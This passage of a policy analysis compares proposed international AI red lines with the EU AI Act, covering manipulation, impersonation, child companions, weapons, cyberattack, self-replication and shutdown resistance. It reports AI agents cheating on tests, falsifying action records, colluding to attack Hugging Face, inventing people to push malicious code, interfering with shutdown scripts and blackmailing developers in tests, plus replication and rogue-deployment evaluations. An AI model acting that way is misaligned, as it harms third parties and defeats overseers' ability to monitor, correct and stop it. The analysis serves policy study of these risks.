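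The studies reached different results on personalisation, which matters because the campaign names "hyper-personalized" disinformation as a central danger. Hackenburg and colleagues tested many more models on a far larger sample, so their result deserves more weight, and it suggests that a lie that works on everyone is the greater worry. Both teams paid people to take part. Most voters in a real election campaign would end the conversation, so the laboratory effects probably overstate what a chatbot could do to an electorate. But the models tested are now old, and newer ones may well be more persuasive.

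Neither experiment shows that the campaign's first condition is met, because it refers to human experts and the people who debated in place of GPT-4 were ordinary participants. To apply it, a regulator would need trials against professional campaigners, and a company could argue for years about which professionals to pick. The second condition, manipulation of large populations, is more useful. Deceiving five million voters with a chatbot no better than an average canvasser is just as objectionable, but the red line as drafted would not cover it. A ban on deceptive automated campaigns above a certain size, with no test of skill and no need to prove harm to each voter, would address the concern better. It would also restrict political speech, so legislators would have to define deception much more narrowly than Article 5(1)(a) does.

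### Passing for human

The EU has no ban on systems that pose as human, but it reaches almost the same result through a duty to disclose. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary of the amendments. The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out the details:

- A provider must design a system that talks to people so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious.
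- A provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- A deployer who publishes a deepfake must say that it is artificial. For satire or fiction, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough.
- A deployer who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

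People must get this information no later than their first contact with the system or the content. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do the marking, and providers who follow it can use it to show that they comply, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains.

A company that sells a customer service bot and hides that it is an AI would break EU law with or without a red line. The maximum fine would be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice. The EU's disclosure duty also has an exception that a strict red line would lack. Police may run a chatbot that poses as a human if the law authorises it for detecting or investigating crime, for example a bot that pretends to be a thirteen-year-old to catch adults who approach children online. The campaign would have to decide whether to forbid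 such police bots.

Article 50 leaves a gap for chatbots because it requires the provider to build in the notice but places no matching duty on the deployer. A deployer could tell a chatbot that discloses it is an AI to write as "Anna from accounts" and then paste the results into messages. The other duties would not cover those messages, which are neither deepfakes nor published to inform the public.

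The European Commission says an AI system that impersonates a particular person may count as having the objective of deceiving people, so it is likely to fall under Article 5's ban on manipulation if it also causes significant harm. If a gang clones the voices of people's children and talks 10,000 parents into sending €300 each, it steals €3 million, but an authority might struggle to call €300 a significant loss for most of the parents. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret significant financial harm before it considers anything further. It has also rejected, for now, a proposal to prohibit cloned voices in consumer products.

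The better argument for banning AI impersonation is that a ban could reach companies that sell voice-cloning tools to fraudsters, because regulators can find and fine these companies. A ban is unlikely to deter the fraudsters themselves, since fraud is already a crime throughout the EU and they commit it anyway. The case for a ban therefore concerns tools that copy real people. For ordinary chatbots, a ban would add little to Article 50 beyond a larger fine.

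Disclosing that a message comes from a machine does not make it less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. People have a right to know what they are dealing with, but a label is no substitute for a rule on manipulation, so Article 50 cannot fill the gap that the election example exposes.

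### Children and AI companions

The campaign's red line on children covers "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors" as well as sexual abuse material, which the EU now bans. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also says companies should assess, before release, how any child-facing system would affect children's rights, and keep monitoring it afterwards, on the grounds that the harm builds up and may not be visible at first.

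The EU AI Act requires providers to give children the same notice as adults that they are talking to AI. Providers can omit the notice if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a standard few seven-year-olds meet. Under a recital of the Act, providers should take age into account if they intend a system for children, but many children use systems that were not intended for them.

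Article 5(1)(b) partly covers manipulative interaction by protecting people whose age makes them vulnerable. The European Commission also sets a lower threshold for harm here, since effects that would be minor for an adult may be significant for a child. Its examples of psychological harm include a companion app that imitates human speech and emotion until users depend on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour.

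Such a case would still be difficult to bring because, according to the guidelines, psychological harm accumulates slowly and is hard to measure. A thirteen-year-old girl who talks to an AI companion for four hours a night may sleep badly, see less of her friends and do worse at school. Her parents may blame the app, while the company may blame something else, such as their divorce. By the time the harm is serious enough for Article 5 and the evidence is clear enough for an authority to act, she may have lived with it for a year or two. The campaign therefore asks for assessment before release, which Article 5 does not require.

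Companion chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission says that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed high-risk uses unless they also recognise emotions. A chatbot faces strict controls if it qualifies as a medical device, which depends largely on how the company markets it. A bot offered as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device, but if the company offers the same bot as a friend who is always there to listen, it may avoid both sets of rules and have to do little more than tell users that the bot is AI.

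The Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. A stand-alone companion chatbot may not count as an online platform, however, because its users talk to the company's software and not to each other. Data protection and consumer law also apply, but they were not written with chatbots that express love to children in mind.

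AI companions came up repeatedly in the 2025 consultation, and one member state asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. The European Commission decided to monitor both and gather more evidence. It answered similarly on addictive design, where it considers the worst cases already covered by Article 5 and other laws. Waiting is more defensible on companions than on emotion recognition, because companions are spreading fast enough to produce evidence whether or not the high-risk rules apply. But that evidence will come from harm to children, and requiring companies to test a product before giving it to children is a fairly modest demand that toy makers already have to meet.

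Some campaigners would go much further. One red line that experts discussed at the Athens Roundtable would stop the public release of any system that can create emotional attachment on a mass scale. That would outlaw almost every successful AI companion, since these products are meant to create attachment, and take them away from adults who know they are talking to an AI and like it. A ban on companions for minors would avoid that objection but raise another, because a company can keep children out only by checking every user's age.

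### Autonomous weapons

The campaign wants to ban weapons that kill without "meaningful human control". Article 5 does not cover them because the Act excludes exclusively military systems. When the European Commission sorted reported AI incidents for its 2026 review, it left out military ones as a matter for the member states.

The proposal is driven by the moral concern that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and by the concern that nobody may be held responsible when it does. If an autonomous drone attacks a wedding, the commander can say that the software chose the target, the manufacturer can say that the commander launched the drone, and perhaps nobody can be convicted. Defenders of these weapons reply that software does not panic or take revenge, and might follow the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. They add that a drone needing a human operator is useless once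 the enemy jams its radio link.

The disagreement is often about the word "meaningful". In one system an officer studies each target for ten minutes, while in another the officer has forty-five seconds to approve each target the software proposes. A human approves every attack in both, but the second officer has no time to check whether the software is wrong. A rule that required only human approval would permit both systems, but one that required real deliberation would cover weapons that armies do not regard as autonomous.

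Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed to attack people. It would regulate the rest by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate. This is stricter than the campaign's position in one respect, since the campaign would accept an anti-personnel weapon if a human had real control over it.

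Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has met under the treaty since 2017. In 2023 the member states asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text, and the states building these weapons are the most likely to do so.

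The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote. On 2 December 2024 it backed further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The vote showed wide support for talks, but the resolution was not binding, and a state could vote for it while hoping the talks would produce no agreement.

The American developer Anthropic has tried to set limits on use by contract. In early 2026 it refused to remove two restrictions from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The restrictions ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the dispute as a sign of momentum and adds that more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their firms to uphold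 the same limits.

The episode shows that a supplier can refuse, but a refusal is a weak red line because it binds only one seller. A ministry that cannot get what it wants from Anthropic can ask a competitor, which is presumably why the employees wanted their own firms to hold the same position. A law or treaty would bind the buyer. The AI Act would not have helped, since both restrictions concern areas that it largely leaves to national governments. A European company in the same position would also have only its contract to rely on.

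### Nuclear command

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes the principle behind its line on nuclear command as "already agreed upon by the US and China". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi did affirm that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the campaign's only line on weapons that the two leading AI powers have endorsed together.

But the agreement is narrower than the campaign's red line. It covers the decision to use the weapons, while the campaign also wants humans to make the critical decisions that come before it. Suppose an AI system that monitors for incoming missiles reports an attack with 97% confidence and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to decide. The president still makes the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, but relies almost entirely on a judgement that nobody has time to check. The 2024 statement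 does not mention early warning, where an AI error could do the most damage.

The statement is also a political declaration, with no inspections or penalties, between only two of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit but did not agree on any. A written commitment by all nine countries to have humans make launch decisions would still be worth having. It should be among the easiest red lines to negotiate, because no leader wants to give up that power to software. Verifying compliance would be far harder, since no nuclear state will let foreign inspectors examine its command system.

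The table sets out how the AI Act treats each of the proposed lines on use.

| Proposed line | Position under the AI Act | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned | Scoring on relevant data, such as credit scoring; national security |
| Mass surveillance | Partly banned | Listed police exceptions, recorded footage, crime prediction by place, emotion recognition outside work and education |
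| Manipulating large populations | Partly banned | Influence on elections that does no significant harm to individual voters |
| Posing as a human | Regulated otherwise, by a duty to disclose | Authorised police systems; deployers who pass off a chatbot's text as their own |
| Child sexual abuse material | Banned | Lawful uses such as criminal investigation and safety testing |
| Hidden or manipulative interaction with minors | Partly banned | Companions that foster dependence without provable serious harm; assessment before release |
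| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act | Everything exclusively military |
| Nuclear command by AI | Outside the Act | Everything exclusively military |

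## Proposed red lines on capabilities: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, self-replication and resistance to shutdown

The campaign's four remaining examples limit the AI system itself, and Article 5 names none of them. The evidence that AI can already do what these red lines would forbid is strong for cyberattack, mixed for help with biological weapons, and thin for copying itself and then evading efforts to stop it.

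### Weapons of mass destruction

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development" of weapons of mass destruction. The Beijing statement from IDAIS is narrower, covering only systems that "substantially increase" the ability to design them. A chatbot that explains how nerve agents affect the body might loosely facilitate a weapon's development, but it adds little to what a student can read in a pharmacology textbook, so it could stay on the market under the Beijing wording. Both texts also refer to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which oblige states to ban such weapons but do not mention AI.

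Campaigners worry most about an engineered pandemic. Few people have the skills to make a dangerous virus, and hardly any of them want to. If a chatbot could teach those skills to anyone who asked, someone who wants to make such a virus might learn how, and the virus would also spread in countries that had banned the chatbot.

Language models already outperform experts on several written tests of biology, including tests of planning experiments and fixing failed ones. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors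 use in gene therapy.

Participants had to work out the procedure and choose the materials themselves. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, and the other group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI | Statistically significant? |
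|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | No |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | No, but close |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | Yes |

AI made no measurable difference to the main outcome, but it seems to have helped participants make more progress. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, finished the cell culture about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but did badly at molecular cloning, where they often supplied the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

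The headline result offers limited reassurance because only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues then pooled data from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32. If 66 in every 1,000 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with AI. The uncertainty range for that second figure is 46 to 155, so AI might have reduced the number who succeed or more than doubled it.

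On the central estimate, the models "facilitate" the work, but few people would say they "substantially increase" anyone's ability to do it. The trial rules out the most alarming possibility, that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. It doesn't rule out a similar effect from today's models, which are more than a year newer, or on people who already have laboratory training and need help with only one difficult step.

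Developers rate the danger higher than the trial would suggest. In 2025 they placed their newest models between medium and high risk for biological misuse, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel kinds. A developer's rating is weaker evidence than a trial, since a cautious company may rate a model as dangerous simply because it cannot rule the danger out. Unlike the trial, though, the ratings cover current models.

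There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. In a March 2026 report, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them, began to list ways people might misuse AI. Such a list would give negotiators something more precise to discuss than the word "facilitate", though it does not show how much AI helps anyone. The campaign wants specialists like those at the OPCW to draft the detailed red lines, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation, signed its call.

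A ban on models that give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction could be worthwhile even without clear proof that any current model does so. If none does, the ban would take nothing off the market now, but it would apply when a more dangerous model arrived. It would mainly burden biologists and chemists, because many of their legitimate questions resemble an attacker's and a cautious developer would make its models refuse both.

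### Cyberattack

The campaign's line on cyberattack would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists the minimum that the line should cover:

- attacks that let novices trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords;
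- agents that can carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure by themselves;
- the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

Other versions differ in scope. The Beijing statement would rule out any system able to carry out on its own a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses, even if the system is never released. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "breaking into computer systems" as an example of forbidden behaviour, which read literally would cover security firms hired to attack their clients' networks. Under its own line, OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached that level.

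The clearest evidence that AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier networks, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network as recently as April.

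Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The article cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that a setup error gave it a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. A member of the public who asked the ordinary version to attack a real bank would face the safeguards and the bank's staff. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could do the same to a bank, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could do so to a small hospital with nobody on duty at night.

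Criminals are already using AI to attack real organisations, though mostly with cheaper tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The tool the NCSC sees most is ARTEX, free software that security staff can use to test their defences. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX in October to compromise the European Commission, which supervises the most capable AI models under EU law.

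On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

The same agencies also provide evidence against the more dramatic claims. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools add nothing a typical attacker lacked. It considers nearly all the attacks it has seen preventable with ordinary good practice, and says the current tools are easy to detect because they make so much noise on a network. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and notes that the FBI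 named no victims and gave no number of incidents. These attacks therefore fall short of the campaign's example of agents that defeat well-defended infrastructure by themselves.

The lack of novelty is not very reassuring. Suppose 1,000 town councils have each left an old login unprotected. A human attacker who checks ten councils a week needs almost two years to check them all, and many will have fixed the problem by then. Software that checks all 1,000 in a weekend with the same technique finds far more of them unprotected. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, explained the danger in roughly this way in November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that people can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale "that was once unimaginable".

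The NCSC also seems more worried about the newest models than about the tools criminals have now. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, the same day AISI published the Zero Energy result. Most attackers currently rely on cheap open models or illegally resold access, but they will probably have something as good as GPT-6.2 Astra before long.

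A ban on the capability itself would also hurt defenders, who use the same skill to find and repair flaws. Horne said that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. The campaign's phrase "uncontrolled release" is a reasonable answer to this problem because, unlike the unqualified wording from Beijing, it would let a developer give a powerful model to banks and software firms while keeping it from everyone else.

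### The July 2026 incidents

People chose the victims in the attacks that the FBI described, but in two incidents in July 2026, AI agents picked targets that nobody had given them.

OpenAI was running a test in which agents had to exploit flaws in software, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat in the test. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but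 joined anyway.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. This is relevant to the Beijing red line against systems that mislead their designers, because developers depend on those records when they investigate an incident.

The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI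 did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The other incident happened at AISI between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cyber test 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted nineteen such actions, seventeen by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

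AISI had made this easier than it should have been. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty instruction also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. That instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task honestly. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

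Both incidents fit a pattern that METR (2026) had described in June, in which agents facing hard tasks routinely deceive or overstep their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The difference in motive makes little difference to Hugging Face, but it matters a great deal for predicting what agents will do next. An agent that cheats to pass a test, unlike one that wants power, has no obvious reason to continue once the test is over.

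The July incidents do not cross the campaign's line on cyberattack, which concerns releasing agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. These agents were still in testing, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. The European Commission questioned the companies afterwards, but Article 5 gave it little basis for action, since the AI Act exempts most testing before release. A red line that covered these incidents would have to limit what developers may do in their own laboratories.

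### Self-replication and self-improvement

The campaign would forbid anyone to develop or deploy systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The Beijing scientists asked for human "approval and assistance", and they counted creating a new AI system of similar or greater ability as replication. If researchers approved an agent's plan to train a better successor but did not help carry it out, the campaign's wording would allow the training and the Beijing wording would forbid it.

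A system that improves itself could be worth a great deal to an AI company, but hardly anyone has a commercial reason to want one that copies itself without permission. Companies will therefore probably resist limits on self-improvement much harder than limits on copying.

The proposed ban on self-replication addresses the fear that a system could spread beyond its developer's control. A developer can shut down a system that runs on the developer's own servers. But if the system has copied itself to computers rented under a false name, someone has to find every copy, and any copy they miss can start spreading again. A system that doubled every day would have more than 1,000 copies after ten days. In practice, each copy of a large model needs expensive chips, so the system would have to pay for them or steal access without being detected.

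Whether a test finds self-replication depends on how much the test requires the model to do. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the red line. They had set up two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, as agents and told them to replicate themselves. One produced a working copy in half of the trials and the other in nine-tenths. But the models' files were already on the computer, and nobody was trying to prevent the copying. Copying files on request under those conditions is an ordinary task for software.

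In April 2025, AISI designed a more demanding set of tests called RepliBench. Its twenty groups of tasks cover getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own files, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. Given ten attempts at each task, it was more likely than not to succeed at least once in fifteen of the twenty groups, and in nine of them even at the hardest level. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

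These models are now old, and the step of breaking into computers has almost certainly become easier since. In forecasts that Google DeepMind published in 2024, experts thought AI might be able to spread by itself across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

More recently, in February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without the company's knowledge or permission. METR examined each company's most capable internal model and sent the company a detailed questionnaire. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the results, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it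 withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

This is probably the best short description of the situation in early 2026, though the July incidents suggest that "small" may already be out of date. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days on a project that OpenAI had not authorised. They did not copy themselves, because OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of agents for the test, so a red line on self-replication would not have covered them.

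### Resistance to shutdown

The campaign's last example, on systems that people cannot immediately terminate once they lose control, comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement by experts and civil society groups. Under the original version, whoever runs a system must shut it down if they can no longer control it. The campaign's version applies earlier and forbids anyone to build a system that could not be shut down in that situation.

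The idea has spread beyond the scientists who first proposed it. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Türk named no system, but researchers at more than one laboratory have reported such blackmail in tests.

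Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran the best-known shutdown test in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and suggested that the behavior came from conflicting instructions rather than self-preservation. The model had been told to finish the problems and to let the computer turn off, but not which mattered more. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the OpenAI models they tested complied every time. Palisade later reported that some other models, including xAI's Grok 4, still interfered with the shutdown despite an explicit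 instruction not to.

The critics are probably right that a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths homework is trying to finish the homework rather than to survive. METR also put little weight on artificial demonstrations when it assessed how inclined models are to misbehave. But a red line on shutdown is a rule about results. If an agent that runs a factory blocks the off switch to meet a production target, the people in the factory are in the same danger as if it wanted to survive. The criticism does show that clearer instructions fix some of these failures, so banning the whole system would be a disproportionate response to those.

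Actual incidents give more reason for confidence that operators can shut agents down, but less that they will notice when they need to. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert and reported no resistance, but by then agents had been acting against real targets for about three days. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the attack on Hugging Face but did not know that it was happening. A system that can be "immediately terminated" is safe only if somebody notices the problem in time, so a rule on shutdown would do little without a duty to monitor.

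Read literally, the campaign's wording of this line could also outlaw publishing any open model powerful enough to escape human control, a consequence its supporters rarely discuss. If a company publishes a model's files for anyone to download, people can run it on thousands of private computers, and nobody can terminate all the copies, even if each one complies with shutdown commands. Some signatories might welcome such a ban, but others would not, since the supporting organisations include Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open models.

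### Why advocates want limits before harm

Campaigners want these four capabilities limited in advance because a fine cannot undo the release of a virus or a permanent loss of control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the *Global Call*, fears that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

Another reason is that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out. If 500 companies have built products on a model that can help with a biological weapon, a regulator who acts against the one product that an attacker used leaves the other 499 untouched. The paper examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer of their own. Their prohibitions concern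 what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

ARTEX shows how little a late response may achieve. The tool came out in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing software, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports a later count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels that had been visible on the internet up to 24 November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security staff, so the figure overstates the number of attackers, but the removal did not stop the tool from spreading.

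Acting early is risky because the forecasts behind it may be wrong. A government that had looked only at written biology tests in early 2025 might have concluded that chatbots could already enable beginners to make viruses. The trial by Hong and colleagues undercut that conclusion a year later, but by then the government might have denied useful models to thousands of students and scientists.

The argument from irreversibility also applies more strongly to some capabilities than to others. Victims can eventually repair the harm from most cyberattacks, and the evidence for AI's cyberattack capabilities is already good, so governments could regulate them as they usually do, in response to past events. A pandemic or a self-sustaining AI system could do permanent harm, but the evidence for those risks remains uncertain. Advocates of red lines therefore most need the precautionary argument where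 the evidence is weakest. This does not make the argument wrong, because conclusive evidence of those risks might come only from a disaster.

Testing before release partly solves this problem, because it can reveal a capability while only the developer has it. AISI learned what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a company network without any company losing its data. But a test can prevent harm only if someone can act on the result, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to do so.

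## What EU law requires where it does not ban

Outside the European Union, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The EU's requirement applies to the most capable general-purpose models and covers all four dangers that Article 5 of the AI Act omits, including biological weapons and systems that resist shutdown. Developers must look for these dangers and reduce them. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, and in practice it leaves developers to propose one.

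### Which models the rules cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is highly capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

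A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its training suggests, and the special duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who took up their posts in June 2026. The Commission must update the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated.

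Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A model trained only on virus genomes might help a weapon-maker more than any chatbot could, but these duties do not apply to it because it can do only one kind of task and so is not a general-purpose model.

The rules on modified models leave another gap. Someone who modifies an existing model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it takes on no duties under this part of the Act. The original developer has to anticipate that its safeguards may be removed, and it cannot use the Act's exemptions for open-source models if its model is classed as posing systemic risk.

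Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The duties in Article 55

Under *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
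- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers have to look in the recitals for the risks, because the article does not list them. *Recital 110* includes lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which covers AI systems that do not do what people want.

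A recital helps courts to interpret the duties but creates none.

*Risk without borders*, by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, compares the Act with nine malicious uses of AI. It concludes that the Act does not directly cover biological and chemical weapons, and it describes a "regulatory vacuum" for AI systems deliberately built to be destructive. "Vacuum" is too strong. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the model's provider to have already tested for such requests and built safeguards against them. A provider that skipped this work has broken the law even if the person never makes anything.

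Elcano is right that the duty is generic. A provider "mitigates" the risk whether its safeguards stop half of all such requests or 999 in every 1,000, and Article 55 does not specify which level is enough.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. The code is voluntary, but a provider that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a European technical standard replaces it. Only one of its three chapters, the one on safety and security, deals with systemic risk.

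That chapter specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or improves itself.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
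- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The last of these reaches further than Article 5's ban on manipulation. The Code would require the provider of the model behind the chatbots that lied to five million voters to consider the risk to the whole electorate before releasing the model.

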